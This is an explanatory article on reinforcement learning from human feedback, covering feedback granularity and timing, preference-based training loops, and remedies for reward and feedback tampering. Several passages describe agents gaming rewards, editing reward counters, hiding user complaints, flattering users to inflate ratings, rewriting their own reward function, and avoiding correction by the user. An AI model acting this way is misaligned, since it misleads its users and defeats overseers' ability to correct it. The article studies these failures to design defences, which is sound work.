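# Granularity of Human Feedback in Reinforcement Learning and the Risk of Tampering

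## How human judgements train an agent, and how an agent can tamper with them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward records how well things went. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For most tasks that people care about, nobody knows how to write down such a score, so researchers have people judge the agent's behaviour and train it on those judgements. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. By 2023 it had become the central method for fine-tuning the best large language models, the programs behind chatbots, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

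Anyone who trains an agent this way has to decide how much behaviour one judgement should cover and when the human judge should give it. Those decisions affect how quickly the agent learns and how easily it can earn good judgements by influencing the judge instead of doing the task.

### Reward, trajectories and the reward model

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At any moment the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. One action and the environment's response make up a step. The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, and a trajectory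 is the full record of its states and actions. A segment, or clip, is a run of consecutive steps from a trajectory.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards scaled down:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now, and with γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount matters because rewards often come late. A chess program, for example, gets its only reward when the game ends, so training has to identify which earlier moves won or lost it, a problem called credit assignment.

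A person could type in a reward after every action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as impractical in most cases because it takes too much effort, the agent has to wait for each number, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. Designers usually put a second program, the reward model, between the person and the agent. People judge a sample of recorded behaviour, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on the predictions. One such cycle is called a feedback round. Designers usually run many rounds because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and old judgements are of little use for evaluating new behaviour.

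The reward model also makes the feedback finer-grained. A person may have judged only long clips, typically by choosing the better of two, but the reward model gives a number for every step. Designers fit those numbers so that their sums over the clips agree with the person's choices. Because the person judged only whole clips, the way the model divides the reward between steps is a guess.

### Three separate choices

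"Waiting until the end" can mean several things, which an example helps to distinguish. Suppose an assistant sends emails for its user. In one episode it arranges a visit from a supplier. It checks the calendar, writes to the supplier, reads the reply, asks the user about dates and confirms. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper on simulating agents that can interfere with their own feedback, uses a similar assistant, whose actions include sending a string of text to an application.

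The **granularity** of feedback is how much behaviour one judgement covers. Suppose the user always gives her judgement in the evening, once the visit is arranged. She can give the whole correspondence one mark, mark a segment such as the haggling over dates separately, or put a tick or a cross beside each email. The timing is the same in every case, and the training algorithm doesn't have to change.

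**When the person judges.** A judgement of a single email can come at different times. The user can approve the draft before it goes out, rate the email just after it is sent while the assistant carries on with the rest, or rate it a week later when she knows whether the supplier turned up. The advantage of judging before the action is that an unsent email cannot have affected the person rating it, though the wording of the draft might still mislead her. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe such an arrangement in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The agent sends a description of a proposed action and acts only after the supervisor has scored it. They call this impractical because a person has to keep pace with the agent at every step.

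**How far back training passes credit.** When each score covers one email and is given just after sending, the training algorithm can count only that email's own score or also credit the email with later scores. Suppose the assistant sends its user a cheerful note about the hours it has saved her. She finds the note pointless and gives it 2 out of 10, but it lifts her mood, and she gives the next six emails 8 each instead of 7. If the discount factor γ is 0, training compares the note's 2 with the 7 that a useful email would have earned, and the assistant learns to stop sending such notes. If γ = 1, training compares 2 + 6 × 8 = 50 with 7 + 6 × 7 = 49, and the assistant learns to send more of them. Training with γ = 0 is called myopic optimisation.

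Timing matters even under myopic optimisation, because an action can change its own score if the score arrives after the action has taken effect. An email that somehow added ten points to the next rating would score highly even with γ = 0. Uesato and colleagues show formally that, in this setting, a standard algorithm ends up maximising the person's true opinion of the action plus whatever the action adds to the score.

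Myopic training also has a drawback. An agent that learned only from instant rewards would have no reason to ask the user which dates suit her, because asking earns no immediate reward. Uesato and colleagues therefore have the person give approval, a judgement of how good the action is overall, including its expected later effects. The person, rather than the algorithm, must then predict those effects. Their proofs assume that the person knows the environment well enough to do this, which is a strong assumption for a long task.

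Each choice can vary independently, but some combinations make little sense. If the user gives one mark for the whole correspondence, the mark arrives as a reward on the last email, and γ = 0, then the agent learns only about the last email.

### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the agent always receives the true reward. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption and expect it to fail in many important applications, because the agent and the people or machines that produce its feedback are part of the same world. In their example, an assistant could get its user addicted to games. Her wishes would then be more predictable and easier to satisfy, so she would rate the assistant more highly.

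Reward hacking means getting more reward than the designer intended. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a badly written reward, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) further divides tampering by whether it targets the reward function, the feedback that trains that function, or the information that goes into it. Feedback tampering, the kind that matters most for the timing of judgements, influences the human judgements from which the reward is learned.

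The email assistant can illustrate each:

- Reward gaming: the designer rewards the number of messages sent, and the assistant splits every reply into three. The counter works as intended, and the rule was a bad one.
- Reward tampering: the assistant finds the file in which the counter keeps its total and edits the number.
- Feedback tampering: the reward model learns from the user's ratings, and the assistant moves her complaints to the spam folder before they reach it.

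Usage of these terms varies. Google DeepMind (2020) uses "specification gaming" to mean exploiting a loophole in the task as written. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats reward tampering as one form of specification gaming. It compares reward tampering to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their salary.

Everitt and Hutter make the difference precise with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, so each delivered diamond earns +1 and each rock −1. The grid also contains a tile that changes the reward for rocks to +1. With one rock and one diamond in reach, the most an agent can earn without using the tile is 1, by delivering only the diamond. An agent that steps on the tile and then delivers both objects earns 2, even though the user still doesn't want the rock.

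In the feedback version, the agent does not know at first what the user values, and learns it by visiting one of two advisers. The expert reports the user's real values. The fool is happy with anything and reports +1 for both objects. A simple reward model treats either report as true, so an agent that maximises its observed reward will usually get more of it by asking the fool. Everitt and Hutter also give hypothetical everyday cases. In one, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect asks its user a loaded question about which objects she would like. In another, an AI that runs a city's services learns that it can submit preferences through the citizens' own web form, and soon uses the form to approve everything it does.

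The distinction matters because gaming and tampering need different remedies. To counter gaming, the designer can make the reward more accurate. A promising way to do so is to let people keep giving feedback while the agent works, so that when it finds a loophole, someone notices and marks it down. A more accurate reward is not enough to prevent tampering, because the designer also has to protect the feedback itself. Everitt and Hutter point out that continuous feedback also gives the agent something to tamper with.

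It is less clear when influence on a person amounts to tampering. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses the term "feedback gaming" for language models manipulating users into giving good ratings, because "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting effect, such as a change in what the user values, though it concedes that the mathematics allows either description. Casper and colleagues report a case nearer to plain gaming, in which a robotic hand was trained to grasp an object from judgements of flat images. It learned to place itself between the judges' viewpoint and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The hand exploited what the judges could not see, without doing anything to them or their ratings. A loaded question does act on the person, if only for a few minutes. For questions of timing, the broader meaning of feedback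 tampering is more useful, because even a brief influence is enough if the person makes the judgement while it lasts.

There is some evidence that gaming can lead to tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of environments that were progressively easier to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in under one per cent of trials, and further training against gaming did not eliminate it. The review also notes that such a curriculum is artificial and may not arise in ordinary training, so the result shows that tampering can develop this way but gives little indication of how common it is.

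### Kinds of feedback by how much they cover

Kaufmann and colleagues classify human feedback by six attributes. One is granularity, which has three levels: step, segment and episode. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses nine dimensions and adds a fourth level of granularity, the agent's entire behaviour. For example, telling a household robot that shirts always go on hangers is feedback about its behaviour in general, not about a particular occasion. The table combines the two classifications with the drawbacks that these surveys and Casper and colleagues describe.

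| Kind of feedback | What the person gives | What one judgement usually covers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A number or rating | A step, a segment or an episode | People calibrate differently, and the order of examples biases them |
| Comparison | The better of two or more examples | Most often a segment, sometimes an episode | No information on how much better |
| Correction | An improved version of what the agent did | From a few steps to an episode | High effort, and it depends on the person's skill |
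| Action advice | A better action for a given state | A step | The person has to imagine how the alternative would turn out |
| Step label | "Good" or "bad" for one action | A step | Tedious over long tasks |
| Reward sketch | A curve drawn while watching a recording | A segment, with a value at each moment | The person has to follow the recording closely |

Scores and comparisons are not tied to one granularity, so the kind of feedback and its granularity are largely separate decisions. The classifications also disagree about corrections. Kaufmann and colleagues place improvements at the level of the episode, while Metz and colleagues describe corrections as covering a small number of steps. The designer decides how large a step is. If each action of a language model is a single token (a word or part of a word), a line of reasoning that a person would call one step is a segment of many steps.

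Comparisons can train an agent to favour an action that the judge values less on average. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a judge always values action A at 1. The judge notices the benefit of action B only 40 per cent of the time, and values B at 10 when they notice it and at 0 when they don't. B averages 4, but it loses to A in 60 per cent of comparisons, so training will favour A. Scores would lead training to favour B, provided that people could give them consistently.

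People can also see more of an episode than they judge at once. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a compromise in which people label single steps but receive the questions in batches from one episode, so that they have the context of the whole episode. This context may not always be enough. In a study that the same survey describes, people marked the points in a recording where an agent moved towards or away from its goal, and the researchers warned that labellers may favour short-term actions that are easy to judge and neglect longer-term ones.

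### Whether to wait

Waiting until an episode ends to give feedback can help protect that feedback from tampering. When judgements arrive during the episode and update the reward at once, the reward at each step depends on feedback from earlier steps. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) models reward learning this way. An agent that sways its user at step 3 can then gain more reward from step 4 onwards, which withholding all feedback until the trajectory is complete would prevent during that episode. However, Kaufmann and colleagues consider finer feedback much easier to learn from, because it simplifies credit assignment, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links shortcuts in software agents to supervision that checks only the final state and leaves the steps in between unconstrained. There is also a safety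 argument against waiting. According to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an assistant that learns from overall satisfaction has a reason to change what satisfies its user, whereas one that learns from evaluations of individual actions gets no reward for such changes. On that view, waiting for results allows manipulation to be rewarded. The two safety arguments are partly about different choices, since one concerns when feedback reaches the agent and the other concerns whether an action gets credit for its later effects on the judge. They conflict in practice because a person who waits for the complete trajectory usually sees the results as well, and rewards whatever produced them.

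## Why preference training collects several trajectories in each round

When people train an agent by comparing its behaviour, a feedback round usually gathers many trajectories, or clips from them, before anyone judges them. A comparison needs two pieces of behaviour, but neither has to be a complete trajectory, so the method doesn't have to wait for finished attempts. Most of the other reasons for collecting several at once are about making good use of human time.

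### The training loop

The standard design comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without giving the agents the real reward. Their loop works like this:

1. Collect behaviour. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. Choose pairs. The program cuts short clips from recent trajectories and picks pairs of clips to show.
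3. Ask a person. A contractor watches both clips and picks the better one, calls a tie or says that they can't be compared. The program throws away the pairs that can't be compared.
4. Fit the reward model. The program adjusts the model so that the clips people preferred get higher total rewards.
5. Train the agent. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
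6. Repeat with the new behaviour.

The agent keeps acting and learning from the current reward model while the contractor is still deciding. The contractor's judgement affects the agent later, through an updated reward model.

In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds. The robot tasks took 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500, at three to five seconds per comparison, so a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than one per cent of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. Results on Atari were more mixed, and the Q*bert agent trained by people never got past the first level. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

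### What a comparison tells the reward model

Fitting the reward model requires a formula that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, liken it to the Elo system for rating chess players. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

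P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the predicted returns, each the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip. If they are 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.13 if they chose clip 1 and 2.13 if they chose clip 2. In the second case, training pulls the two predicted returns closer together or reverses their order.

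The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns, so adding 10 to both, which gives 13 and 11, leaves it at 0.88. A single trajectory has no second return to compare with. If the program compared it with itself, the formula would give 0.5 whatever rewards the model predicted, so the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

Ibarz and colleagues note that a comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is, so a pair of clips worth 10 and 11 points gets the same label as a pair worth 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the size of the gap only from other pairs that involve rewards in between, so the clips need to show a range of behaviour.

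The missing constant can also do harm. If it is added to every step instead of every clip, it still cancels when the clips are equally long, so the comparisons can't reveal it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a maze in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. A learned reward of +1 per step fits the comparisons of equally long clips just as well, but it makes staying away from the goal forever the best policy. The problem disappears when every episode has the same length. Christiano and colleagues did remove episodes of varying length, but for another reason. An episode that ends when the robot falls over gives away information about the task, according to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the extended version of their paper.

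### Two clips from one trajectory

Both clips in a pair can come from the same trajectory. Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from their Atari agents, so each iteration of training was in effect one long episode of 100,000 steps. The program picked 25-step clips at random from that episode, so a single trajectory was enough for a round of comparisons.

Comparing clips from a single trajectory can't show whether a different approach would have ended better, because the trajectory has only one outcome. If the email assistant wrote to a supplier on Tuesday and again on Thursday, its user can say which email was better, but she can't see what would have happened if the assistant had opened with a different offer.

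Clips from one trajectory may also be too alike. Ibarz and colleagues observe that when an agent explores little, people have few differences to judge, so their feedback gives it little information. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, many pairs had no points in either clip and ended in a tie.

The clips also start from different situations, so a person may be judging the agent's luck as much as its play. Using separate trajectories doesn't solve this by itself. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, clips almost never started from the same state, and the researchers told contractors not to worry about how the agent had got into its position. Language model responses are easier to compare because a model can answer the same prompt repeatedly.

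### More pairs, better pairs and cheaper labour

K trajectories can be paired in K(K−1)/2 ways, so 4 trajectories give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking. This produced roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

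The pairs are not independent. If answer A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C, so the third comparison adds no information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model overfits if the designer shuffles these pairs into the dataset. To prevent this, designers usually keep all the pairs for a prompt in one training batch and average their losses. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

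Many pairs also aren't worth a person's time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) drew both answers from the same policy, and they were often so similar that neither was clearly better. A large pool lets the program look for better pairs. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they showed to people. They trained three reward models on different samples of the judgements and chose the pairs on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks, this method did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice and dropped the method.

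Comparing trajectories from two policies has worked better. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use preferences to learn a correction to a human-written reward function. In each round, they pair trajectories from the current agent with trajectories from a reference policy, which can be older or cruder. In one task, the agent controls some of the cars where an on-ramp joins a highway, and the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The agent learns to block the ramp so that nobody can merge and highway traffic stays fast. The fault is easy to see next to a trajectory of ordinary driving. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four test environments, although simulated judges supplied the preferences.

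Labour has fixed costs too. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated human feedback for language models, also hired crowd workers, paying each one $6.50 to read the guidelines and complete a qualifying round of 24 pairs. It then paid $0.25 per pair, in batches of 15, for about 20,000 pairs over two weeks. Christiano and colleagues had contractors sign up for time slots and play the game for five minutes before judging it. This overhead is per worker or per session, so it doesn't determine the size of a round, but it makes calling someone in for a single comparison wasteful compared with keeping them busy with a stock of clips.

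### Groups of answers in language-model training

Language models often train on groups of trajectories even when no person compares them. In group-relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, the model writes several complete answers to the same prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides the result by the spread of the scores. Training makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

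Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and two are right. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives the right answers +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, before any scaling. A single answer would always get zero, because the average would be its own score. The same happens in a larger group if every answer gets the same score. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes this problem for tasks with checkable answers, where the attempts at a prompt produce no learning signal if all are right or all are wrong.

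Larger groups make this less likely. If a model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, all the attempts in a group of 4 will be correct about 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent for a group of 16. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* instead pools the answers to a whole batch of prompts and ranks them by the model's confidence, so two equally correct answers seldom get the same reward.

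The extra trajectories here provide a baseline, the group's average score, for judging each answer. This is needed because a score of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. In the basic version, each score covers a complete answer and every token gets the same credit, although some newer methods form groups at individual steps.

### Whether ratings remove the need for several trajectories

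A person can also rate one trajectory at a time, say as bad, neutral or good. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes R4, a method that learns from such ratings. The training algorithm still compares trajectories, even though the person doesn't have to.

R4 needs more than one trajectory because it trains the reward model by correcting how the model ranks them. It sorts the rated trajectories into classes and draws one from each class. It then adds up the predicted rewards along each trajectory, ranks the trajectories by these sums and measures how far the ranks are from the human ratings. For example, suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, where 2 is best, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The errors are 1, 0 and 1, so the mean squared error is 2/3. Training changes the reward model to reduce this error.

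The trajectories don't all have to come from the same round, however. Once people have rated some behaviour in each class, the algorithm can compare a single new trajectory with old ones. Pairwise comparisons can also use clips from outside the round. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, paired clips from their agent with clips of an expert playing, and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. So preference learning needs several trajectories in total, but collecting them in the same round is convenient and keeps the data up to date.

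Some methods learn from a single rating without ranking anything. One earlier method, which Kharyal and colleagues use as a baseline, divides a scale of predicted returns from 0 to 1 into bands and trains the model to place each trajectory in the band that matches its rating. The designer must choose the boundaries, and training pushes all trajectories with the same rating towards the middle of their band. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can rule out the person's true reward function, even when the ratings are all correct.

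In one study, eight participants each gave 100 ratings in one or two robot tasks. They used between 4 and 12 rating classes, and some classes contained only one trajectory. Agents trained with R4 learned faster and performed better than agents trained with the older method. In separate tests with simulated judges, R4 also matched or beat three comparison-based methods in all six tasks, even though a person must look at two pieces of behaviour to make a comparison and only one to give a rating.

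It is less clear whether people find rating or comparing easier. Participants in the R4 study reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they gave only ratings. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They also tested a simulated judge that reported each clip's exact total reward. Comparisons worked much better than these scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

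### The cost of large, infrequent rounds

Collecting many trajectories in each round uses evaluators' time efficiently, but the agent then trains for longer on old judgements. Those judgements provide little information about its newer behaviour, and training reinforces any behaviour that the reward model overrates.

Christiano and colleagues tested the extreme case by collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model learned only part of the real reward from these early comparisons. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

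More comparisons don't necessarily stop an agent from exploiting errors in its reward model. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, each trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In none of the nine games did the new agents do significantly better than agents whose reward model was still learning, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In those three games, their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly valued. When feedback continued during training, performance still dipped at times, but Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation.

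This is good evidence against stopping feedback. It is weaker evidence on whether to update the reward model every hour or every day, because both experiments compared continuing feedback with none. Ibarz and colleagues did collect labels at two frequencies, after every iteration from a simulated judge and about every six hours, or once in 12 iterations, from human judges. The agents with human judges did clearly worse in three games. But the human judges also made mistakes and rewarded things that the game score doesn't, such as staying alive, so the delay may have contributed little to the difference.

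Both teams asked for the most feedback early on. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robot comparisons, and 500 of the Atari comparisons, from an untrained agent. After that, the Atari rate fell roughly in proportion to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), where T is the number of frames of training so far. The rate halves by 5 million frames and falls to about a ninth of its initial value by 40 million. According to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, this balances the need for a decent reward model at the start against the need to judge new behaviour later. The Atari program also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old ones would not outweigh new ones.

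More recent results suggest that the best schedule depends on the method. R4 also collects more feedback early on. When Kharyal and colleagues removed this feature, R4 did about as well in two of three tasks, and when they added it to the competing methods, those got worse. The reward-repair experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that a fixed reward model can sometimes remain useful during further training. After the final round of preferences, they trained agents on the repaired reward for longer than before. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic lockdown tasks, but eventually fell in the task of giving insulin to a diabetic patient.

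### How long the compared items should be

Shortening clips saves human time, but only down to a certain length. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on the robot tasks and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Cutting clips to less than one or two seconds saved little time, because people needed a moment to understand the clip. They therefore chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time still grew in proportion to clip length. They estimated that comparing whole trajectories, as some earlier researchers had done, would take about ten times as much human time per comparison.

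Clips also have a less obvious drawback. When Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula, they assume that people choose between clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards inside each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where the clip leaves the agent. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

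Knox and colleagues propose that people choose by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that an agent could still collect from a given state. Take a maze in which every step costs 1 point, and an agent that starts 5 steps from the goal, so that V(start) = −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal. The rewards add up to −2 and V(end) is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip it takes two steps away. The rewards again add up to −2, but V(end) is −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Partial return rates the clips as equal and predicts a coin toss. Putting regret into the Bradley–Terry formula instead gives a probability of 0.98 that a person prefers the first clip.

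To test this, Knox and colleagues taught crowd workers the rules and scoring of a delivery game on a grid and asked them to compare clips. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it produced better policies. However, the regret model assumes people can recognise good play, which is less likely when they know little about the task. Regret is also harder to compute, because V must be re-estimated whenever the learned reward changes.

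How people judge clips also depends on what the designer asks. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to count only events they could see, which is close to asking for partial return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether designers can influence these judgments. Teaching people to compute either partial return or regret moved their choices towards that measure. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less consistent effects. When people learned the measure in one game and then judged another, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, possibly because regret was too tiring to work out. In the first game, however, reward functions learned from the choices of people trained to use partial return performed comparatively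 poorly.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the regret model gives the same probabilities as the partial-return model when two trajectories begin in the same state and run to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results. V(start) is then the same for both trajectories. V(end) is zero because no more reward is available, so nobody has to guess what happens afterward.

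Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill compared whole trajectories in their work on repairing rewards because they wanted their simulated judges to choose as people would. Simulating regret on clips would have taken too much computation in their tasks, which have continuous states and actions, and simulating partial return on clips would have produced choices that people don't make. With whole trajectories, they could add up the rewards. This made credit assignment harder, because an insulin trajectory has 5,760 steps and each comparison produces only one judgment on all of them. They suspect that this caused some of the noise in their results. They chose whole trajectories to solve a simulation problem, so their choice isn't evidence that real people should wait for complete trajectories. In the insulin task, people would have to study two records of 5,760 steps for every comparison.

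## The case for waiting until the trajectory is complete

People take a long time to judge whole trajectories, so the main reason to wait until one is complete is safety. If judgements affect the reward only after the attempt is over, the agent can't raise its reward during that attempt by influencing the judge. This argument follows from published models of reward learning, although the papers that present those models recommend other remedies.

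### What an agent has reason to influence

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that matters, such as the state of the environment or the user's feedback. A solid arrow means one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into an action marks information the agent has when it chooses.

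Everitt and Hutter use these diagrams to work out where an agent could gain reward by tampering. Influencing something can help the agent get reward only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. When the email assistant writes to a supplier, the email affects the reply and the reply affects whether the visit takes place, so the assistant has a reason to influence the reply. The email also takes up space on the supplier's computer, but no reward depends on that. The weather may determine whether the supplier turns up, but the assistant can't change it.

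Some paths to a reward run through the agent's own later actions. Suppose the reply matters only because it tells the assistant which date to book. The assistant then benefits from a clear and accurate reply, and gains nothing from a false one. An agent has a reason to control something, rather than learn from it, only if a path leads from that thing to a reward without passing through one of the agent's later actions.

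The rule identifies behavior that could increase an agent's total reward. Whether it does depends on the size of the rewards, and whether a real agent discovers it depends on the training algorithm, the data and luck.

### The path that live feedback opens

In the model of reward learning by Everitt and colleagues, the user gives feedback Dᵢ at each step i, based on the states and actions so far. The reward at that step is

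Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

where M is the reward model and Sᵢ is the current state. The reward at step 2 therefore depends on the feedback from step 1, which depends on what the agent did at step 1. That gives a path:

action at step 1 → feedback at step 1 → reward at step 2

No later action of the agent lies on this path, so the agent may gain by controlling the feedback.

Suppose the designer freezes the reward model when the episode begins and adds new feedback only after the episode ends. The reward becomes M(Sᵢ | D_old), where D_old is the feedback from earlier episodes. The agent's actions in the current episode can't change D_old. They still affect the new feedback, but that feedback doesn't affect any reward in the same episode.

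A two-step episode shows the difference. At each step, the email assistant can do its work or lobby its user, for example by telling her how well it is doing. Work normally earns a reward of 1. Lobbying earns 0, but it makes the user so generous that, if she gives feedback live, she rewards work at the next step with 5.

| Plan | Live updates | Updates after the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Work, then work | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
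| Lobby, then work | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Lobbying wins by 5 to 2 when the reward model is updated live, but loses by 1 to 2 when it is frozen. The user is just as easy to flatter in both cases, and freezing the reward model works even if nobody detects the flattery.

Myopic optimisation would also remove the incentive. With a discount factor γ, lobbying first is worth 5γ under live updates and working twice is worth 1 + γ, so lobbying is the better choice only if γ is above 1/4. But a low γ also stops the agent from learning useful actions whose benefits come later. Freezing the reward model doesn't require a low γ, so the agent can still learn from delayed results within the episode. The person also doesn't have to predict those results, as she would when giving approval. This is probably the best reason to prefer waiting to myopic training.

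The protection comes from the timing of the feedback, so the calculation would be the same if the user marked every email separately in the evening.

Whether waiting removes the reward for lobbying or only delays it also depends on which reward model scores the finished trajectory. If the program stores the trajectory, updates the reward model with the user's new feedback and then recalculates the rewards, lobbying raises the reward of the trajectory that contains it, and again wins by 5 to 2. The same problem arises if there is no reward model and the user's mark at the end is itself the reward.

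### Planning with the current reward function

A frozen reward model prevents the user from correcting the agent's reward during an episode. Everitt and Hutter discuss a way to keep live corrections by changing how the agent plans. At each step k, the agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function, Θₖ. It maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps t, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). They call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Schmidhuber (2007), who was designing programs that could rewrite their own code.

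In the lobbying example, such an agent values "lobby, then work" at 0 + 1 = 1, even though it would receive a reward of 5 under live updates. It therefore chooses to work, and the user's feedback can still change its reward function at the next step.

Planning ahead doesn't prevent tampering by itself. Many planning agents learn to predict rewards from the ones they have received. If such an agent tampers by accident and receives a high reward, accurate predictions will include high rewards for tampering, and the agent will plan to do it again. To avoid this, the agent has to be able to use the actual reward function to evaluate hypothetical states. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes the same remedy for reward models, with the current model scoring future outcomes during planning.

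When an agent's goal can change between steps, its behaviour depends on whether it takes those changes into account. In one version of Everitt and Hutter's grid world, the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Walking past the user corrects the function, and other tiles let the agent alter the reward for each object. If the agent scores plans with its current reward function but foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid her. It walks past her, its reward function is corrected, and it gathers diamonds.

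The version that accepts correction has to ignore a fact about its own future, so it will walk over a tile that corrupts its reward function if that is the shortest route, and it won't repair the channel through which the user corrects it. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it would cooperate.

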